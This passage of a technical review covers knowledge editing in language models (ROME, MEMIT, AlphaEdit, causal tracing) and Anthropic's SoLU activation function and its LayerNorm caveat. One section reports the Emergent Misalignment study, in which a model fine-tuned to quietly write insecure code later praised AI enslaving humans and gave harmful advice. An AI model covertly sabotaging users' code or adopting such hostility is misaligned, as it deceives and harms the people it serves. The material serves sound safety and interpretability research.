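*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the formula predicts real side effects. ROME computes its key from the subject alone, so two facts about LeBron James, such as his team and his citizenship, have almost the same key. According to the formula, $p$ is then close to 1 and the second edit should largely overwrite the first. When Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J, the keys for facts about the same subject did have a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The same weakness appeared in ROME and another related method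 across three models. Fine-tuning and knowledge-neuron edits did not show it, but they were worse at editing in general.

The editor wants to change only where James plays, but ROME changes the layer's output whenever his name appears, so the unit is too coarse.

### How models degrade after many edits

Editors usually want to make more than one change. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using false facts from the CounterFact dataset. Efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the percentage of questions about similar subjects for which the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the inserted one. For example, after an edit about Paris, the model should still place Marseille in France.

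| Model | Method | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 63.6 |

Both measures compare two answers, so random choice would score about 50. After 2,000 ROME edits, both models scored close to that. They had lost many of the new facts as well as the neighbouring old ones. By then, the earlier methods' scores on six general language tasks were also approaching zero on Llama 3. MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, which retained nearly all the edits, but specificity still fell by about 20 points.

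Hu and colleagues followed the decline more closely by repeatedly editing GPT-J with ROME and tracking its confidence in unrelated facts. The confidence fell gradually until the model had forgotten them. The formula predicts this, but the experiment doesn't show that facts with a larger $p$ were forgotten sooner. Without that comparison, the evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that superposition is the fundamental reason for the failure.

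One edit is sometimes enough to ruin a model, so accumulated interference can't be the whole explanation. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, and its average perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.8 to 44.5. In extreme cases it exceeded one million. The formula allows for this damage, because if $k_e^T C^{-1} k_e$ is unusually small for some key, then $p$ can be large for many other keys at once. An oversized $\delta$ would also cause such damage. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights was much less affected, with perplexity rising only from 9.46 to 9.59.

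### Finding a fact does not tell the editor where to change it

Researchers chose which layers to edit by first trying to find where the model stores facts. Their usual method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the subject's word vectors so that the model can no longer give the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. If much of it does, those layers supposedly store the fact.

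Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. If tracing found the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing suggested that many facts were stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing within that range still changed them.

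They also found that the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and that adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. These figures make tracing's failure look slightly worse than it is, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other measures of success, including those for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and for a second model and dataset.

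Tracing also helps little in predicting the success of other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods to try erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer even when the subject is noisy. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and its best result came from the noisy-subject edit, which closely resembles the tracing procedure itself.

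Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, and an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. If an edit works almost as well at layers that don't store the fact, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stores it. This undermines a common argument for particular units, including knowledge neurons, in which researchers find a component, edit it, see the behaviour change, and conclude that they have found where the behaviour is.

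These results concern short factual sentences and whole layers, so locating a behaviour may still help with other kinds of edit. Choosing neurons carefully clearly helped in the edits that targeted outdated library calls and unwanted English.

### Old facts that survive an edit

If an edit overrides a fact instead of removing it, the old fact should still be recoverable. Holmov and colleagues tried to recover it by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They used 3,000 edits to different facts to train one mask, a list of weights to set to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while zeroing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original's. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

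The mask removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of one layer's weights and reversed between 68 and 82 percent of the unseen edits, depending on the model and method. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it removed 10 percent of the layer's weights, or about a million, and reversed 82 percent of the edits. In 77 percent of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it had been before the edit. Removing the weights also repaired some of the damage to that model, lowering its perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, but it raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5 in Llama 3.2 after MEMIT edits.

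One mask works for many facts, so these weights evidently don't store any single fact. Holmov and colleagues argue that they carry a mechanism common to all the edits. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and attention blocks in later layers respond to it so strongly that the new answer outweighs the old one. Later MLP layers contributed broadly similar amounts for original and edited facts. The mask removed the excess in attention. Applying it before editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 percent.

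The unseen edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so we don't know how well one mask would work for very different facts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the edited layer still holds the old fact, because a mask that simply disrupts the strong signal would let the other layers' answer through either way. In fact, the formula forces the edited layer to write the new value for the edited key. The experiment does show that the model as a whole hasn't lost the old fact, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' explanation.

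This failure of coverage is serious for someone who wants to remove a private address, because the model stops giving the address when asked, but anyone who has the weights and a suitable mask might still recover it. The same failure may also explain why editing a fact often doesn't change its consequences. If Messi's old club is still stored elsewhere in the model, the model can use it to answer questions about his league.

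### Editing only in unused directions

The interference formula implies that stored facts stay intact through any number of edits if the changes to $W$ have no effect on any stored key. AlphaEdit uses this idea. Fang and colleagues collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, found the directions in activation space along which these keys have almost no component, and restricted every edit to those directions.

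In algebra, they looked for a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect. An edit of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves $WK_0$ exactly as it was. The directions that survive the projection form what they call the null space. AlphaEdit chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small.

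After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 98.9 percent, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT. The model's scores on the six general tasks held up even after 3,000 edits. Specificity was 67.9 percent, much better than MEMIT's 51.6 but still far below the unedited model's 89.5. The proof that stored knowledge stays unchanged evidently does not cover most of what the specificity test measures.

One reason is that real keys use every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the protected keys use it, is below 0.01. They also estimate the null space from a finite sample of keys, so the protection is only approximate, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out.

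Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the projection has little effect. In Llama 3, only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold, so $P$ leaves nearly every edit almost unchanged. Removing the projection while keeping the penalty on the size of the change barely affected efficacy, specificity or success on paraphrases, whereas changing the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, greatly affected all three. This needn't contradict the gains that Fang and colleagues reported over MEMIT, because AlphaEdit also replaces MEMIT's way of protecting old keys with this plain penalty.

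They then lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions. Specificity improved, but the edits became much less successful because the removed directions also held information the edits needed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off, which is worst when the new fact's key lies mostly in directions that existing keys already use.

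No projection can avoid this trade-off, because facts about the same subject have nearly the same keys. Protecting Messi's nationality by projection would also prevent the editor from changing his club. If his nationality were left out of the protected set, the editor could change his club, but the edit might also change his nationality.

Yang and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, so they have an interest in showing that AlphaEdit's falls short. They estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, then penalise changes to the sensitive ones more heavily. Their method's specificity on Llama 3 was 75.7 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for AlphaEdit in the same tests, and efficacy was about equal. The improvement is small, but it suggests that single weights may be reasonable units for deciding what an edit should avoid, even if they are poor places to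 put a fact.

Later tests also found limits to how many edits AlphaEdit can make. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits. After 5,000, efficacy was between 48 and 49 percent in all four models they tested, no better than guessing. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also reports that Llama 3's general abilities collapsed over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, and that the main directions in its weight matrix rotated by large amounts.

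Some results from the reproducibility study are hard to interpret. GPT-J's efficacy fell to 48 percent after 5,000 edits but returned to 98 percent after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation. Edited models also wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though their efficacy and specificity matched the published values. The cause could be a fault in the released code or damage that those measures don't detect. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, a likely cause is an extra normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the layer's output and breaks the assumption that an edit only adds to it.

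AlphaEdit is clearly better than ROME and MEMIT at making a few thousand edits on the models it suits. It succeeds more because it keeps edits small than because it finds directions that no other fact uses.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

All these edits concern facts, and their usual side effect is that the model forgets or confuses something. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen to elicit such answers, it gave them about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost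 never did.

Because gradients overlap, training on insecure code will affect some other behaviour, but the overlap doesn't explain why it should lead to hostile replies. One possibility is that the neurons that help write insecure code also happen to help produce hostile replies. The other is that the training examples strengthen a feature such as "the assistant wants to harm the user", which makes both the insecure code and the hostile replies more likely.

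A control experiment favours shared meaning over accidental sharing of neurons as the explanation. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Writing the same code presumably involved most of the same neurons, so accidental sharing should have caused similar damage. The comparison is imperfect because a model that already expects insecure code when someone asks for it has less to learn from the examples, so training would change its weights less.

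Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI provide more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. One feature that became more active also responds to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. An accidental overlap between unrelated features would be unlikely to produce such a recognisable character.

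This kind of side effect isn't clearly a case of real dependence either. Messi's league has to change with his club, but a model can write insecure code without calling for anyone to be enslaved. The two are connected only because people who would secretly sabotage a customer's software are more likely to be malicious in other ways, which the model has presumably learned from text. Giving every feature its own neuron would not prevent this, because training could still strengthen the neuron for malice, but it would make the change easier to notice and reverse.

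## Softmax linear units: an activation function meant to give each neuron one meaning

The edits described so far all start from a finished network. Another approach is to change the network's design before training so that features end up on single neurons, which would then be good units to edit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), giving the MLP layers of their language models a new activation function called SoLU. Far more neurons then seemed to have a single meaning, and the models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. But the researchers also found signs that the seemingly missing features were still present, in activations too weak for anyone reading the neurons to notice.

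"Softmax Linear Units" is about understanding networks and tests no edits, though it expresses the hope that the work will help people who edit knowledge in models.

### Multiplying each neuron by its share

In this section, $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the activation function, one for each neuron. Transformers at the time often used GeLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, had proposed as an alternative to ReLU. GeLU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number itself:

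$$\text{GeLU}(x_i) \approx x_i \times \text{sigmoid}(1.7\,x_i), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Each neuron's factor depends only on its own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_1} + e^{x_2} + e^{x_3} + \dots}$$

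The multiplication is entry by entry, so a neuron's output is its input times its share. Exponentials grow quickly, so the largest inputs take most of the total and leave little for the others. The paper gives three examples with four neurons, shown here to two decimal places:

| Before SoLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

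In the first example, the large entry gets a share of about 0.95, so it keeps almost all of its value. In the second, each neuron gets a share of a quarter, so its value falls by three quarters. GeLU would have left each of those four neurons at about 0.85. In the third, the two large entries split nearly all of the total share, and the two small ones fall to almost zero.

The first two examples slightly exaggerate the difference, because (4, 0, 0, 0) is twice as long as (1, 1, 1, 1). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU turns it into four entries of ½, a vector of length 1. A feature on one neuron therefore comes out almost four times as strong as an equally strong feature spread across four neurons, which should push training toward putting features on single neurons.

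Elhage and colleagues had listed several properties that might discourage polysemanticity, and SoLU has three of them. Large activations suppress small ones, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. Most outputs are close to zero. The function is also superlinear, so doubling an input more than doubles the output. With the other three neurons at zero, raising one input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.48 to 1.42.

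Real layers are much wider than four neurons, so a neuron needs a much larger input to get a large share. In a layer of 4,096 where all the other inputs are zero, a neuron with an input of 4 gets just over 1 percent of the total. It needs an input of about 10 to get most of it. Unless a few inputs are far above the rest, SoLU makes the whole layer's output very small.

### The cost in performance

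In preliminary experiments, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Larger models lost more performance. The theory of superposition predicts some performance loss.

The researchers then put an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of activations $a$ and divides by their standard deviation:

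$$\text{LN}(a)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i - \bar a}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of the activations, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets the scale $\gamma_i$ and the shift $\beta_i$ for each neuron.

Adding the extra LayerNorm recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with GeLU and one with SoLU and the extra LayerNorm, from about 10 million to 50 billion weights. For each pair, they used the difference in loss to estimate how large a GeLU model would have to be to match the SoLU model. This was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the SoLU model's actual size, and 1.01 times for the largest model. In most cases the losses differed by no more than about 0.01, compared with total losses of 1.6 to 3. Training with SoLU took less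 than 1 percent longer. The researchers had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so if anything the comparison favours GeLU.

On seven standard tests, SoLU models and ordinary models mostly scored about the same, but SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The TriviaQA result may mean that SoLU left no room for some rare facts, which a crowded layer would be expected to store in shared neurons. But only two tests showed clear differences, so neither difference is strong evidence of a real effect.

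Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found a difference between SoLU and GeLU models that ordinary tests don't show. They connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map, using models with three or four layers and at most 13 million weights. At every layer where they tried this, connecting early SoLU layers to later GeLU layers gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a hidden layer can hold.

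Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, so the penalty wasn't just due to SoLU models being hard to join to other models. But these models were thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and Brown and colleagues don't claim that the result would hold at that size. The result is a reason to treat equal performance as a finding about loss and test scores, not as evidence that the two kinds of model represent the same things.

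### Reading 660 neurons blind

Elhage and colleagues compared neurons in five pairs of models, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all, and added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages of text that made the neuron fire strongly, with stronger activations highlighted in deeper red. The evaluator had one to two minutes to look for a pattern and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as anything to do with music. The three evaluators were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

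| Model | Neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 64 layers | 42% |
| LayerNorm without SoLU, 16 layers | about halfway between the other two |

We calculate that the standard error of the difference between two samples of 60 neurons is about 9 percentage points. A gap of 25 points is nearly three times that, and similar gaps appeared at four model sizes, so chance is a poor explanation. At 64 layers, the gap is 25 neurons instead of 20, or about one standard error, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

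Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. They suggest that its neurons might still have one meaning each, but that these meanings may be more sophisticated and take more than two minutes to recognise. Alternatively, something about very deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect.

If the extra LayerNorm accounts for half of the improvement, SoLU itself accounts for only about 12 points. The estimate for LayerNorm alone comes from one sample of 60 neurons, so the split could easily be quite different.

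One evaluator judged about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, a much larger difference than the other two evaluators found (about 40 and 60 percent). In retrospect, the first evaluator seemed to have been stricter and less willing to ignore weak activations. The researchers are rightly cautious about drawing conclusions from one person's scores.

The test did not check whether a neuron responded to every instance of a pattern. Evaluators saw text on which the neuron fired, but no separate examples of the same pattern on which it might not fire. A neuron that responded to only half of all mentions of apples could pass, and deleting it would not remove the neurons that handle the other half.

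### What the clean neurons looked like

The researchers also explored their SoLU models informally, and some of the neurons they describe look like excellent units for editing. One neuron in the one-layer model seems to fire only on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Because the model has no later layers to complicate the neuron's effect, its weights show directly which tokens it makes more or less likely, apart from the influence of LayerNorm. The neuron makes fragments in mixed upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely. An editor could therefore predict much of what deleting it would do.

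Larger models had neurons that responded to more specific things. Three early neurons seemed to represent the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, without firing for the English word. These were an advance for Elhage and colleagues, who had previously made almost no progress in understanding neurons in the first MLP layer. A neuron in the middle layers seemed to fire on numbers only when they counted people. Near the output, one neuron fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell "stragglers".

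Some neurons in small models seemed to split into several in larger ones. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers (a notation programmers use) became separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. This would make narrow edits easier, but a broad edit would require finding more neurons.

These neurons are selected examples, and the researchers did not search systematically for equally good ones in ordinary models. A stricter test is whether a description of a neuron predicts where it will fire in text not used to write the description. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a six-layer SoLU model in *N2G*. Their program took ten of the 20 passages that most activated a neuron, removed words that made no difference, tried likely substitutes for the rest, and built a graph of the tokens and contexts that made the neuron fire. They then used the graph to predict activations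 in the other ten passages, counting a neuron as firing when it reached half of its maximum activation.

On tokens where neurons actually fired, the average $F_1$ score was 0.74 in the first layer but only 0.42 in the last. The graphs match exact tokens, so they would do badly on a neuron for an abstract idea that many different words can express. The lower score therefore needn't mean that later neurons have more meanings. Foote and colleagues did not run the same test on GeLU models, so we can't tell from these scores whether SoLU helped. The test also used only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't cover weaker activations, where the problem turned out to be.

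### Why LayerNorm undoes the suppression

Elhage and colleagues came to believe that LayerNorm had restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. They examined the activations right after SoLU, but the rest of the network receives them after LayerNorm, when they can look very different.

The algebra is short. Write $Z$ for the sum of exponentials in the softmax denominator, so that SoLU$(x) = x\,e^{x}/Z$. Every neuron in the layer has the same $Z$. If $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x\,e^{x}$, then dividing every entry by $Z$ divides both of them by $Z$ too. Leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$ and the learned scale and shift,

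$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \frac{x\,e^{x}/Z - m/Z}{s/Z} = \frac{x\,e^{x} - m}{s} = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

Because $Z$ has disappeared, a model trained with $x\,e^{x}$ in place of SoLU would behave identically, as the paper points out. Dividing by $Z$, which made features that span many neurons look weak, still affects the activations a person reads but has no effect on what the model does.

The following example with eight neurons is our own. One feature sits on a single neuron, with input (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and another spans four neurons, with input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). (The spread feature has to leave some neurons at zero, because LayerNorm turns a list of equal numbers into zeros.)

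| | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.18 |
| Length of the vector after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.37 |
| Largest entry after LayerNorm | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| Length of the vector after LayerNorm | 2.83 | 2.83 |

After SoLU, the largest entry for the first feature is 19 times the largest for the second, so someone looking at the first neuron could easily dismiss the second feature's 0.18 as noise. After LayerNorm, the ratio is only 2.65, and the two vectors have the same length, because LayerNorm gives any list of eight numbers that aren't all equal a length of √8. The spread feature therefore reaches the next part of the network at full strength, as four entries of 1 and four of −1.

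This works only when no strong neuron is active at the same time. Suppose the first feature appears together with one that spans neurons 5 to 8, so the input is (4, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). After LayerNorm, the first neuron is still about 2.65, but neurons 5 to 8 are only 0.04 above the unused neurons 2 to 4. Without the strong neuron, the gap would be 2. The exponential makes the strong entry much larger than the others, and LayerNorm then divides everything by a standard deviation that mostly reflects that entry.

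Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models had two tiers of features for this reason. Features on single neurons would dominate whenever they were present. The others would have a large effect only on text where no strong neuron fired, because LayerNorm would then magnify them.

### The neuron for "left" and "right"

If this is correct, LayerNorm should raise some activations unrelated to a neuron's apparent meaning. The researchers tested this by collecting examples at every level of activation, both before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before, especially among the weaker activations.

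One author more carefully checked a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fit this description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it.

The eight-neuron example shows how that can happen. Before LayerNorm, the first neuron responds to the spread feature only 5 percent as strongly as to its own feature, which puts that response among its weakest activations. After LayerNorm, the figure is 38 percent, high enough for the spread feature to appear among examples that a reader would take seriously.

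The check was informal. The author knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, and he examined only one neuron this closely. The researchers thought the effect was too striking to result from bias, but repeating the check blind on a few dozen neurons would have been much more convincing.

The finding also casts doubt on the main result, because the evaluators had judged neurons by their strongest activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made that seem less likely, at least for designs that push strong activations towards a single meaning. SoLU is such a design, and it changes the activations the evaluators judged, so it could raise the score without removing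 any of a neuron's other meanings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned the year before that the examples that activate a unit most strongly can mislead. Their remedy was to test on several collections of text. This would only partly help with SoLU, because a neuron's other meanings can be absent from its strongest examples in every collection.

### Another explanation for the recovered performance

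Elhage and colleagues treat these results as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that spanned several neurons, and it recovered once an extra LayerNorm could bring them back. But an extra LayerNorm in this position also helps models without SoLU.

In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) had already added a layer normalisation after the activation function in models with GeLU, along with two changes to the attention block. With equal computing time for the new and ordinary models, perplexity fell from 21.09 to 20.34 in a model with 125 million weights and from 12.21 to 11.94 in one with 1.3 billion. Removing any one of the three changes made the results worse. They explain the improvement in terms of training stability rather than features, because the extra normalisation evens out the size of the gradients between early and late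 layers.

Our rough calculation suggests that general benefits of LayerNorm could account for some of the recovery, but probably not most of it. In the SoLU paper, a 5 percent difference in model size corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.01. At that rate, a model 30 to 50 percent smaller has a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 higher. Shleifer and colleagues reported that all three changes together lowered loss by 0.02 to 0.04. The two papers use different data and models, so this comparison is only a guide.

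Normalisation may also help a SoLU model more than a GeLU model simply because SoLU can make a layer's output very small, a possibility the calculation doesn't cover. One could test this by replacing the LayerNorm after SoLU with multiplication by a fixed number, which would correct the overall scale without magnifying weak vectors more than strong ones. If performance still recovered, the argument from SoLU to superposition would be much weaker; otherwise, it would be considerably stronger than it is now.

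### What deleting a clean-looking neuron might do

Suppose an editor wants a SoLU model to stop handling "left" and "right" and deletes the neuron that responds to them. After LayerNorm, that neuron also contributes to unrelated features, so deleting it removes that contribution on texts that have nothing to do with left and right. The edit looks safe because the neuron's strongest activations all relate to "left" and "right".

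In the eight-neuron example, deleting the first neuron removes one of the four that carry the spread feature. An editor who relied on the activations after SoLU would expect to lose almost nothing, because its activation is only 0.18. In an ordinary model, the editor would have some warning, because a neuron that visibly fires for both Korean text and web requests doesn't look safe to delete.

The effect of deleting a neuron also depends on where the editor deletes it. Setting its column in $W_{\text{out}}$ to zero removes it after LayerNorm and leaves the other neurons' activations unchanged. Setting its activation to zero before LayerNorm changes the others too, because it changes the average and standard deviation that LayerNorm uses to normalize them.

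That change can be very large. With the earlier input (4, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the strong first neuron leaves the feature on neurons 5 to 8 with a gap of only 0.04. If the editor sets the first neuron to zero before LayerNorm, the remaining entries are tiny, so LayerNorm magnifies them and the gap grows to 2. Deleting one feature has made another about 50 times stronger. This can happen even if the first neuron has only one meaning, so a monosemantic neuron can still be a poor unit to edit in this design. In a real layer, other neurons would usually be active too, and the jump would be smaller.

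There is little experimental evidence on how serious these problems are in practice. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in a hackathon report, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model by taking the 10 percent of activations that were smallest before LayerNorm, deleting the corresponding values after it, and recording the change in loss. If weakly active neurons carried important features, some of these deletions should have raised the loss a lot. No group of especially damaging deletions stood out, either in this experiment or when they repeated it with all the activations.

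They also looked for places in a text where the MLP layer mattered a great deal but no single neuron was much more active than the others. A feature spread across many neurons should be active in these places, and LayerNorm should magnify the activations there more than elsewhere. They found no difference between these places and random ones.

This is weak evidence against the two-tier account. Bagiński and colleagues warn that they worked quickly and had not carefully checked their results, and they say the question remains unresolved. They used a small set of sentences written by ChatGPT, which may contain few of the rare features that are most likely to share neurons. A feature that spans hundreds of neurons would also lose little when one of them is missing, so a plot of individual deletions could miss it. For the same reason, an editor might delete a single neuron without noticeable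 harm and still do serious damage by deleting 200.

### Whether SoLU was still an improvement

Elhage and colleagues consider SoLU a net gain because they could understand many more features than before, including in the first layer. They accept that it may have made some other features harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who saw only the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood everything.

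This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, because a researcher who cannot yet interpret the MLP layers is better off with a partial list of features than with none, provided they remember that the list is partial. The blinded test is decent evidence that SoLU lengthens the list in models of up to 40 layers, though it reveals little about what else the neurons representing those features do.

The case for SoLU is much weaker for editing. A design that makes a neuron's main feature clearer but its other features harder to see could make editing mistakes more likely. "Softmax Linear Units" does not compare the side effects of deleting a SoLU neuron with those of deleting a GeLU neuron, a comparison that would settle the matter. The gain in interpretability was also smallest in the largest model.

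*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) builds SoLU into small image networks to reduce interference between features. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in 2023 that designing networks for sparse activations was not enough to prevent polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues from the LayerNorm problem that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive to pack features together as strong as before, so it recommends constraining the network as a whole.

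## Letting only a few neurons fire

SoLU makes weak activations small, but the LayerNorm after it can make them large again. A stricter design sets all but a few activations to exactly zero, so LayerNorm can't magnify them. Researchers at Anthropic tried this and gave it up. In 2026, a small language model built on the same idea produced neurons that look much more like good units for editing, but it needed a much wider layer.

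### Why Anthropic stopped redesigning its models

Bricken and colleagues expected a model without superposition to predict text worse than an ordinary one, but thought it would still be very useful for research. They trained models with sparse activations, and in the extreme case allowed only one neuron to fire at a time. This removed superposition, because features can't overlap when only one neuron is active, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues decided that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model, and turned to decomposing trained models with sparse autoencoders.

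They explain the failure with a tiny example. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron fires, and has to guess among three tokens when it doesn't, so its average loss is

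$$\tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

The preference is much stronger when each feature is rare. In this set-up, a neuron that fires on a fraction $q$ of texts lowers the loss by

$$-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

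which is largest when $q$ is one half. With 100 equally common features, a neuron for one of them lowers the loss by 0.06, while a neuron that fires for any 50 of them lowers it by 0.69. It makes no difference whether the 50 have anything in common.

The result depends on the loss function. If training minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities instead, both neurons would give an average error of ½, so training wouldn't favour either. Bricken and colleagues accept that squared error avoids the problem, but language models don't train on it.

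The example also has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero, so sharing neurons couldn't lower it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out monosemantic neurons in a layer wide enough for its features, though nobody knows how wide that is for ordinary web text.

### Monosemantic neurons in a toy network

The year before, two of Bricken's co-authors, Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, had obtained monosemantic neurons with Evan Hubinger. The main network in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* receives 64 numbers, a random mixture of 512 features, and has to recover the features with a layer of 1,024 neurons. On average, eight features are present at once.

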